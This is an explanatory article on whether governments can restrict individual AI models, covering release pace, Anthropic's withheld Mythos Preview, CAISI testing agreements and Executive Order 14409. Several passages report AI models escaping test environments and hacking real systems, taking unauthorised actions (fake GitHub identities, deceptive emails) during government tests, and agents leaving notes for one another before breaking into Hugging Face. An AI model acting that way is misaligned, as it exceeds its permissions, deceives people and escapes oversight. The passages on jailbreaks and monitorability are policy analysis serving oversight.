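# Can governments restrict particular AI models when new ones appear every week?

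## How AI models are released, and what a government could restrict

Selective restriction of artificial intelligence (AI) is a government measure that limits access to one named model, version or function rather than to a whole class of AI systems. The idea is appealing because developers release new or revised models almost every week, while a law takes years to write and pass. If officials knew what each model could do, they could restrict the few dangerous ones and leave the rest of the technology free to develop. Whether that works depends a good deal on how companies build, change and sell their models.

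### What a developer releases

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, is a neural network that uses billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, to turn an input into an output. Developers set these numbers in two stages. In pre-training, the network learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast body of writing and computer code. In post-training, developers adjust it to follow instructions, use tools and decline some requests. Developers don't choose the resulting abilities one by one. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes how simple text prediction yields surprisingly broad capabilities, and warns that dangerous ones can arise unexpectedly and go undetected.

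A frontier model is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones available at the time. The most capable model is usually overtaken quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmark scores into one capabilities index. It found that OpenAI's GPT-4 had the longest lead on the index, roughly a year after March 2023, and that the second-longest lead lasted a little over three months.

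Users reach a closed model only through the servers of its developer or a partner, so the company can withdraw access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters, and anyone can copy, run and alter them. This difference matters most for safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from giving harmful help it could otherwise give. One common safeguard is a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it flags as dangerous. A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works for a whole class of harmful behaviour. The developer of a closed model can patch a jailbreak once it learns of one. Someone running a downloaded open-weight model can leave the filters out, so they don't need a jailbreak to get past them.

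### The pace of releases in 2026

Epoch AI's table of the models it has scored lists 58 released between 1 January and 13 August 2026, nearly two a week, compared with 43 in the same period of 2025. Only four of the 58 set a new high score: OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex (5 February), GPT-5.4 Pro (5 March) and GPT-5.5 Pro (23 April), and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (9 June). The table omits models that Epoch did not score, so the total number of releases is higher. Another tracker, recorded in DemandSphere's *Changelog* (2026), grew from 66 models on 25 April to 121 on 8 October.

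Releases are less frequent if only flagship models are counted. *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, counts eight from Anthropic, six from OpenAI and at least 28 from ten Chinese developers combined between 1 January and 22 September. That is about one every six days, not counting Google, Meta or xAI.

Most of these releases are revisions of older models. According to DemandSphere, GPT-5.5 was OpenAI's first fully retrained base since GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and Epoch's table lists twenty OpenAI models released in between. Grok 4.7, which xAI released in September 2026, also had a new and larger base. Google built Gemini 3.8 Flash on Gemini 3.7 Flash, which was then three weeks old. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, used the same base as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from further post-training.

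A regulator that studied only new base models could miss large gains that come from revisions. By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3's score on ExploitBench, a test of attacking software, rose from 24.4% to 54.4% without new pre-training. Screening only for overall records would also miss some advances. Willison (2026), in *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, describes most new models as incremental improvements, a few of which are enough to make something work that used to fail. His example is Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, which in November 2025 made coding agents reliable enough for daily use. Neither set a record on Epoch's index.

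Customers also switch to new models quickly. Most AI traffic at Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, ran on models less than two months old, according to *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026). If a government took two months to prepare an order against a model already on sale, much of that traffic would have moved to other models before the order arrived.

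### Why "a model" is a poor unit for a rule

Trackers disagree about what to count. On 13 August 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a new version of V4 Pro, which it had first released in April. DemandSphere treated the new version as a refresh and left it out. Epoch listed it separately and scored it almost six points above the April version. The best models were then gaining about 14 points a year, so the difference equals about five months of progress at the frontier.

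A model's name doesn't reliably identify one network either. In September, DeepSeek retired V4 Flash and redirected requests for it to V4.1 Flash, which has a different architecture. Customers who changed nothing were switched to the new network, and it would have been unclear whether an order against "V4 Flash" covered either network or neither. One network can also have more than one name. Anthropic sold the same network as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, each with its own set of safeguards. Where weights are public, other companies make their own versions. Fireworks AI's Ember-1, for example, is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

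A legal text therefore has to define the models it covers by something more stable than a name. One option is the computing power used in training, which can be measured before a model is tested. Epoch AI, for example, defines frontier models in its database as those in the top ten by training compute at release. But GLM-5.3 gained its skill at attacks after pre-training, and Anderljung and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that better data and new algorithms can also bring a model to the state of the art. They define frontier models by capability, as general-purpose models that *could* have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, but concede that this definition is not precise enough for regulation.

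### What can be restricted

A government could intervene at six points between the first training run and the copy on a stranger's computer.

| Object of the restriction | What the measure stops | What goes on regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The making of a new network | Use of every existing model |
| Internal use | The developer's own work with an unreleased model | Public use of older models |
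| Release | All access from outside the company | The developer's internal use |
| List of users | Access for anyone not on the list | Use by approved organisations |
| One function | Help in one field, such as finding software flaws | Every other use |
| Published weights | Copying and altering by anyone | Access through the developer's servers |

A ban on training has to be based on a forecast, because there is no model yet to test. A company can also use a model internally without releasing it to the public. Anthropic estimates, according to 新智元, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. A ban only on release would still allow that work, including any contribution it makes to the next model.

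Developers already use the milder measures voluntarily. On 30 September Google released Gemini 4 Argon to vetted cyber defenders before offering it to paying customers. Google says the model can find and patch critical software vulnerabilities autonomously. A release to a short list of approved organisations, before or instead of a public one, is called a limited preview. The approved organisations are often called trusted partners, and they usually work on finding and repairing software flaws before attackers can exploit them. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in mid-August but withheld the weights for about two weeks, until a safety review was over.

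Restricting a single function disrupts users least. Cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 5.5 go to an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8, and flagged biology requests go to Opus 5, according to the newsletter *Last Week in AI #345* (2026). Fable 5 works similarly, and Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking company, relays Anthropic's statement that the switch happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This low figure suggests that a government could ask for this kind of restriction and still leave nearly all users with access to the model. It is weak evidence of safety, which depends on whether the classifier catches the right requests.

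### Notice, testing, decision, restriction

Advocates of selective restriction make their strongest case when they present it as a procedure. Officials are notified of a model, test it, decide whether it is dangerous, and restrict only the dangerous part. This places little burden on everyone else if few models raise new dangers and those dangers lie in a small share of what the models do. Legislators also don't have to predict next year's technology. But each step has its own requirements, and the restriction does little good if an earlier step fails.

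A government needs notice before a model is released, at least for open-weight models, and the notice has to cover revisions. Public information is not enough. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, ran its LongCat-2.0 anonymously as "Owl Alpha" on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, where it topped the coding charts for about two months before Meituan acknowledged it. When another unnamed model appeared there in August, DemandSphere inferred from technical traces that it was GLM-5.3, but it was a different model from the same company. Even Epoch, which runs automated searches every week, aims to list major models within two weeks after release. Only the developer knows in advance what it will release, so a government needs either a law that requires developers to report releases or a developer willing to share its plans.

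In pre-release testing, a government or another party evaluates a model's capabilities and safeguards before the public can use it. Testers need the model without its safeguards to learn what it can do, and with them to learn what an ordinary user could get it to do. They also need skill, because the way a test is set up can affect the score more than the model's ability does. Anthropic published scores on the Terminal-Bench 4.0 benchmark of 10.3% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 70.6% for Sonnet 5.5. DemandSphere refused to record the lower score because it judged a change in the test software much more likely than a 60-point jump in ability. An official with a week to decide would have to judge which explanation was right.

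Deciding whether to restrict a model requires a threshold, a person with authority to apply it, and some view of the model's benefits, since the same skill at finding software flaws helps both those who repair software and those who attack it. Suppose officials had set the threshold at GPT-5.3 Codex's record score of 5 February. By 13 August, twelve later models in Epoch's table had passed that score, from five companies, two of them Chinese. This is only an illustration, because the index measures general ability rather than danger, but it weakens the argument that few models would need attention. If the threshold stayed fixed, it would cover more models every month. Officials could keep the number small by raising the threshold as the best models improved, but they would then be allowing in August the same level of ability they had restricted in February.

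Finally, restricting a model requires legal power over the developer, an order narrow enough not to affect the rest of the model, and a developer technically able to comply. The restriction also needs a way to end, or a temporary hold becomes a ban. Governments need not take all four steps. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that in May 2026 the White House was considering a formal review of new models, and that some officials wanted the government to have first access without the power to block a release. That approach would include notice and testing but rely on persuasion instead of the other two steps.

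### Where the idea comes from

In an early paper, *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argued that governments could not govern AI well because they lacked detailed and timely knowledge of it. They proposed that governments build a permanent capacity to measure what AI systems can do and how people use them, much as states track inflation or traffic. Among other things, this would let governments intervene earlier and more lightly than they could through regulation. Without it, they predicted, deployments would surprise policymakers and lead to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". Governments would study only what any customer could buy and would seek no privileged access to companies. That limit has become a weakness, because it prevents governments from knowing about a model before its release.

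A 2023 white paper by Anderljung and colleagues, whose contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, called for safety standards for frontier models, registration and reporting to show regulators what was being developed, and means of enforcement, possibly including licences to deploy or even develop the models. A risk assessment would determine whether each model could be released without restrictions, released with safeguards, or not released at all. The paper also called for a new assessment when significant information about a model's capabilities emerged after release. By 2024 such requirements were standard proposals. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) lists risk assessments and security measures among the things a regulator could require of frontier developers.

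An older problem underlies both papers. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy whom Whittlestone and Clark cite, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a society can easily steer a technology while it is young, but does not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, the technology is embedded in the economy, and controlling it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the worst problem was dust from untarred roads. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would help much, and preferred decisions that are easy to reverse if they turn out wrong.

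Selective restriction tries to avoid the dilemma by dealing with one model at a time and testing it so that officials learn about its harms earlier. This is plausible for a closed model, because the company can still withdraw or change it after harm appears. Publishing the weights removes that option within hours, so officials need to learn about the harms before publication if they are to act in time.

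### Rules for uses instead of models

Others argue that governments should regulate what people do with models rather than the models themselves. The computer scientist Andrew Ng made this argument in 2024 against SB 1047, a California bill that would have put safety duties on developers of very large models. He said that an electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and that the law should regulate the bomb rather than the motor. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because it did not consider whether people would use a system in a high-risk setting.

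This approach avoids the counting problem. Fraud and computer intrusion are crimes whatever model the offender used, so officials don't have to decide whether an updated model counts as a new one. The approach also suits many of the harms that worried Whittlestone and Clark, such as facial recognition and biased software, where an identifiable organisation runs a system for an identifiable purpose. Anderljung and colleagues partly agree, and leave narrow systems, such as one that searches for toxic molecules, to more targeted rules.

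The two camps disagree about how much a penalty after the fact can do. It deters a bank or an employer, but it does much less against an anonymous attacker abroad and cannot undo the release of a pathogen. For harms like those, the developer may be the only party a government can reach in time, and the dispute is then about how likely such harms are and how much a given model adds to what an attacker could do without it. Limiting a single function combines the two approaches, since it targets a use but acts through the model. It works only as well as the classifier can tell a defender's request from an attacker's, and the two may be worded identically.

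## Claude Mythos Preview: a model withheld by its developer and limited by the White House

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it had decided not to release publicly. Anthropic withheld the model because of its skill at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break in. It instead gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything comparable. Eleven organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access.

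Anthropic expected other developers to build models with similar abilities soon, and it wanted to give defenders a head start. It wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement of the programme, that it could not release such models more widely until safeguards could block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try those safeguards first on a less capable model. US officials already knew about Mythos Preview because Anthropic was discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with them.

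### What the tests showed

According to Anthropic, the model found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and found nearly all of them without human guidance. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem. Maintainers had patched both by the time of the announcement.

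A company that calls its own product dangerous is also advertising it. One administration official, quoted in Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, accused Anthropic of "fear tactics". Evidence from outside the company therefore counts for more. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, provided some in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It used capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

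AISI also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI had also given the model access to the network and told it to attack. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once inside, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

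This is a narrower finding than Anthropic's claim that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws. The two are compatible, since finding a flaw in code is a different task from carrying an attack through a whole network. Later checks mostly supported Anthropic on flaws in code. Its progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), covers 1,752 reported flaws in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six independent security firms, found that 91% were real and that 62% deserved the rating.

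In May AISI tested a newer version, still called Mythos Preview. This version completed the same simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which the April version had failed, in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). An approval of "Mythos Preview" based on the April results would also have covered the stronger May version.

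OpenAI also had a model with some of the same skills, GPT-5.5, which it had put on sale in April. Anyone could pay to use it while Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, the stronger of the two. AISI had estimated in February that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and both models "substantially exceeded" that pace, as quoted in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

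### The White House objection

Anthropic soon proposed giving about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, for a total of about 120, and the White House told the company it opposed the plan. *The Wall Street Journal* reported the objection on 29 April, and an administration official confirmed it to Bloomberg anonymously, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

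Officials had two reasons for limiting access. One was the risk of misuse, which presumably rises with each organisation given access. The other was that the National Security Agency was already using Mythos Preview, and officials worried that Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve 120 organisations without degrading the government's own access. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who believed that Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Anthropic had signed deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom for more capacity, but it would take time to come online.

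The worry about misuse had some basis. On the day Anthropic announced the limited release, when the list of those allowed access was at its shortest, a small group of people in a private online forum gained access to the model without permission. Bloomberg News reported the breach later in April, and Anthropic said it was investigating, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access*. The details remained unclear.

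Anthropic rejected the argument about capacity. "Compute is not a constraint," a spokesperson said in a statement printed in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, adding that the company was in "collaborative conversations" with the government about bringing in more parties. The printed statement gave no figures, so outsiders could not judge who was right.

The two reasons deserve different weight. Fear of misuse is a reason to restrict a dangerous model whoever makes it. The concern about capacity was a large customer's complaint about sharing a supplier, and more servers would have resolved it without making the model safer. Limiting access for that reason also worked against the purpose of Glasswing, because organisations kept off the list could not use the model to look for their own flaws. A law that allowed officials to restrict models only on grounds of danger would rule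 out the second reason. No law was involved in April, so officials could give both.

Nobody published a legal basis for the objection, and the news reports, which rest on unnamed sources, cite no statute, licence requirement or formal order. The White House still had considerable influence over Anthropic, which gave the company good reason to listen to an informal objection. In February President Trump had told the government to stop using the company's technology, after the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk in a dispute over military uses of Claude. Anthropic was fighting those measures in court. Meanwhile, civilian agencies wanted Mythos Preview, and the White House was working on an executive action that would let them use it.

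Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, told Axios that "regulating by contract" gives a huge amount of power to whichever agency negotiates the contract. She was speaking about the Pentagon's dispute. Her point applies at least as well to the objection over Mythos, because there was no contract term for the company to contest or for a court to read.

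On 2 June, less than five weeks after news of the White House's objection broke, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the programme's original 50 or so. The new total of about 200 was well above the 120 that the White House had opposed. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic credited several weeks of close work with its partners, the security industry and the US government, which suggests that officials had settled or dropped their objection. New members had to meet security requirements before they got access. Anthropic did not say whether they included the 70 organisations it had proposed in April.

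### Why this was an easy case

Anthropic itself did nearly all the work of restricting Mythos Preview. It told officials about the model, published test results, judged the model too dangerous for general release and chose who could use it. The White House only had to object to expanding the list of users.

The model was also closed. Users reached it through Anthropic's own service or the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so nobody had to recall copies. Anthropic admitted users one organisation at a time, and the 70 organisations had never had access, so no existing user lost anything. An order against a model already on sale would have broken products that customers had built on it and prompted complaints from them.

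Even under these conditions the restriction was leaky and brief, and it rested partly on a reason unrelated to danger. It also depended on a judgement that Anthropic could revise at any time. On 2 June the company wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities, and that it knew of no other developer that did. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. The safeguards may well have become good enough in that week, but Anthropic both set the standard and decided when its safeguards met it.

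The list became a permanent arrangement on 6 October, when Anthropic opened an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three levels of access. Security professionals can apply to use Anthropic's most capable models with fewer blocks, and Glasswing members moved into one of these levels. An application process suits the scale of the problem better than a hand-picked list, since Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

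### Later restraint by Google and Anthropic

Google made a similar choice on 30 September. Outside its own teams, it gave Gemini 4 Argon only to members of its Fairwind Program. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) describes the program as a limited access programme for governments and trusted partners. *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (Riley, 2026) reports that more than 650 organisations had signed up by then. That is about thirteen times the number on the first Glasswing list. Fairwind members got a version without the safeguards against cyber misuse, because those safeguards also interfere with defensive work.

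Google said it was delaying a broad release because releasing abilities at this level "requires a phased approach". Zorz (2026) reported in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* that Google was still adjusting the safeguards with feedback from early testers, and first wanted stronger protection against cyberattacks and against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access to models before release. It planned to give paying customers access next, whereas Anthropic had said in April that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available.

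Thousands of Google employees were already using Argon while the public waited for access. Events in 2026 had given developers reason to worry about risks inside their own companies. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that over the summer, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others escaped their test environments and in some cases hacked into real systems.

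On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said it would use the delay to "improve the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment" (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers and users intend. Security matters because stolen weights, like published ones, can be run without the developer's filters. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

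Some coverage confused this with a separate measure, Anthropic's pause on the general release of new frontier models. The company had paused releases because it found that its classifiers for catching misuse did not yet meet the standard that more capable models require. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a further rule bars the company from using any model that advances the frontier in research aimed at improving later models until 14 days after it has trained that model.

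A six-week delay is a real concession if Amodei is right that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares, listed only eleven days earlier, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's trading is weak evidence, since prices move for many reasons, but it counts a little against the assumption that a listed company can't afford to slow down.

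### When a developer does not volunteer

Amodei hopes restraint will spread. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that responsible practices attract recruits and customers, which pushes competitors to copy them. Google's release of Argon fits that account, though Google may have had the same worries on its own. Amodei also accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real", and a trailing company has more to gain from selling what the leader withholds.

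A government dealing with such a developer would lose most of what made the Mythos case easy. Officials might first see the model when customers did. They would have to test it themselves and defend their results and their judgement of the danger against a company with good reason to dispute both. An informal objection might achieve nothing if the company was foreign or had no federal contracts to protect. If the company had published the model's weights, officials would have no list of users to limit.

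Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, which meant as early as December 2026, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse. Amodei writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. He no longer relies on their goodwill alone and has asked Congress to require developers to hold such models back.

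## Government testing before release: the CAISI agreements and Executive Order 14409

US officials learned about Mythos Preview because Anthropic chose to tell them. The government also has two standing arrangements for finding out what unreleased models can do. One is a set of testing agreements between developers and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. The other is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It put security agencies in charge of a separate process for models with strong cyber capabilities. Both arrangements are voluntary for developers, and neither gives officials the power to stop a release.

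### What developers hand over

CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up under a 2023 executive order and the Trump administration later renamed. It announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had renegotiated the two older agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities.

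CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), described the terms of the agreements in general language. They let CAISI evaluate models before and after release and do joint research with the developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Specialists from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, presumably so that testers can use secret knowledge of weapons and attack methods.

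Early access doesn't guarantee that testers find problems before the public gets the product. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a web summary of an OpenAI update, describes a July 2025 example in which CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI used the time to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released version and found new vulnerabilities. The findings helped OpenAI, but they came after customers already had the product.

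By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. Counted from the first agreements, that is about two a month, far below the pace of releases. CAISI can keep up only by choosing which models to test, and it probably relies on developers to point out which revisions matter.

NIST says the agreements are meant to share information, encourage voluntary product improvements and give the government a clear understanding of what AI can do. If CAISI found a dangerous ability in a model, it could warn the developer and other agencies, and the developer would then decide whether to release the model.

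Some commentators support this approach. The James Madison Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, endorses a proposal by the policy writers Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier that developers share models with materially new capabilities a few weeks before release. Officials could then identify threats and coordinate a response through existing channels. The proposal would need no new law. The institute also warns that a regulatory choke point would become a political tool for whichever administration inherited it.

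The proposal suits dangers that outsiders can reduce in those few weeks, such as software flaws that a vendor can patch. It is less useful if the only good response is to keep the model off the market.

### Money and staff

CAISI does this work on a small budget. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that it received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. The number of companies with agreements rose from two to five over that period. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which House members asked for more money in April, says CAISI's share came out of $55 million for all of NIST's AI research and measurement work.

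Hiring is a problem too. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted to recruit talented people for "tours of duty". The administration also reportedly pushed out one CAISI director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Chris Fall replaced him.

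Officials and legislators agree that CAISI needs more money, but not on how much. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), presented on 16 June, gives CAISI's current funding as $11.0 million, slightly above FedScoop's figure, and the request for fiscal 2027 as $28.0 million. The money would pay for testing on cybersecurity and on chemical and biological threats, and for analysis of frontier Chinese models. A bill to establish CAISI in law would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million. He proposed that amount in committee but then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know what CAISI would require.

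### The British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work and is also not a regulator. It has published much of the outside evidence on frontier models, including the Mythos Preview results. CAISI also publishes some evaluations, including one of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

The British institute tests for more than dangerous skills. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical document for OpenAI's September flagship model, has sections on the institute's evaluations of alignment and monitorability. Monitorability is how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour, for instance by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

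Tests in July 2026 showed that government testing has its own risks. The institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol access to the internet for cybersecurity evaluations and turned off key safety classifiers. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the models then took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute says the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours and were not separate incidents. Its researchers still don't fully understand why the models moved from the test environment to real targets.

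The institute is building new network controls and real-time monitoring. A testing body that wants to test models with their safeguards off must be able to contain them, which takes money and skilled staff. This need is a better argument for a larger CAISI budget than the number of models alone.

### What Trump signed on 2 June

Trump had an earlier version of the order ready but dropped it on May 21 instead of signing it. *What the new AI cybersecurity order signals for content licensing* (Duque, 2026) describes visible disagreement inside the administration over how far to go. A commentator quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found the leaked draft and the final text almost the same. The one major difference he found was that the period for government review fell from 90 days to 30, which he called a very small concession.

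It looks larger to a developer. A 90-day review could have used up nearly all of even a long lead over other frontier developers, and a 30-day review uses about a third of such a lead.

Section 3 of the order (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*) gave officials 60 days to build two things. It put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge, and gave the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, only a consulting role. OpenAI had wanted CAISI to run the evaluations. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, praised CAISI's "sophisticated testing" and worried that companies would not know how much scrutiny to expect from the NSA, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

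Officials first had to build a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and other security officials. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

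The second was a voluntary framework with three parts:

- A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered.
- It can give the government access to a covered model, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property, for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model "to other trusted partners".
- It can work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get early access, with the aim of strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

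Many reports misdescribe the second part. Forlini (2026), for example, wrote in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the 30 days come before public release, but in the order they come before the limited preview. If a developer plans to give a model to selected banks and software companies on 1 October, officials could have it from 1 September. The public might get it on 2 October or in December, because the order sets no interval between the preview and general release. The 30 days therefore don't limit how long the public might wait. They don't guarantee testers a minimum period either, since a developer that offered one week would still be within "up to 30 days".

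This sequence resembles Project Glasswing, with the government getting access first. The order also supports defenders by telling the Homeland Security Department to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The process is better designed to give defenders a head start than to decide whether a model should be released, because it has no step at which an official approves or rejects a release.

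Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Trump probably had little choice but to leave one out. According to an article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, he could not lawfully have created a licensing system without an existing law or a new one from Congress, and courts would quickly have stopped an attempt.

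The clause ruling out licensing may matter less than the benchmark. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) observes that Section 3 rules out licensing but also creates the main thing a workable licensing system would need: a government test of whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Congress could later attach a legal consequence to that test. Section 3(c) also didn't remove powers that officials already had under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

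### The unpublished framework

A White House official said the framework was complete by the 1 August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials presented the framework to a group of companies that also included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it in *The Many Open Questions*.

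Most public information about the framework comes from unnamed people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Scoop* reports that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports that open-weight models are exempt, including many of the leading Chinese releases.

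The order defines covered models differently, as those whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold set by the NSA, whether or not their weights are public. The framework's phrase "national security risks" could include biological weapons as well as hacking, or it could be a loose description of the cyber benchmark. The developer of a model that is strong in biology but mediocre at hacking would have trouble telling whether it was covered.

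Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit versions as close to release as possible. The results then apply more closely to the product customers will use. AISI's tests of Mythos Preview had shown how far an earlier version can fall short of a later one.

The disadvantage is that officials see the model late, after the developer has chosen a launch date and may have used the model internally for months. Nolan relays OpenAI researchers' account of how their agents came to break into Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. The researchers traced the incident, which OpenAI disclosed in July, to early May, when agents testing an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another. A review of near-final models would have started too late to catch this behavior.

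One reported provision might apply to companies' internal use of their models. According to Axios, during the 30 days "employees would be limited from accessing models", which would be kept in high-security storage with detailed logs of who opened them. Nolan reads this as a limit on the developer's own staff. If that is right, accepting it would be a striking concession, since companies use their best models to build the next ones. But the order also calls for protection against insider risk while the government has access, so the limit could apply to government employees instead.

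### How later models went through

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the best-documented case since August. In an interview on 2 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that the administration had reviewed the model and called the review a "productive process". He said the review was voluntary and added, "But we of course did it", as quoted in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). OpenAI began releasing the model the next day.

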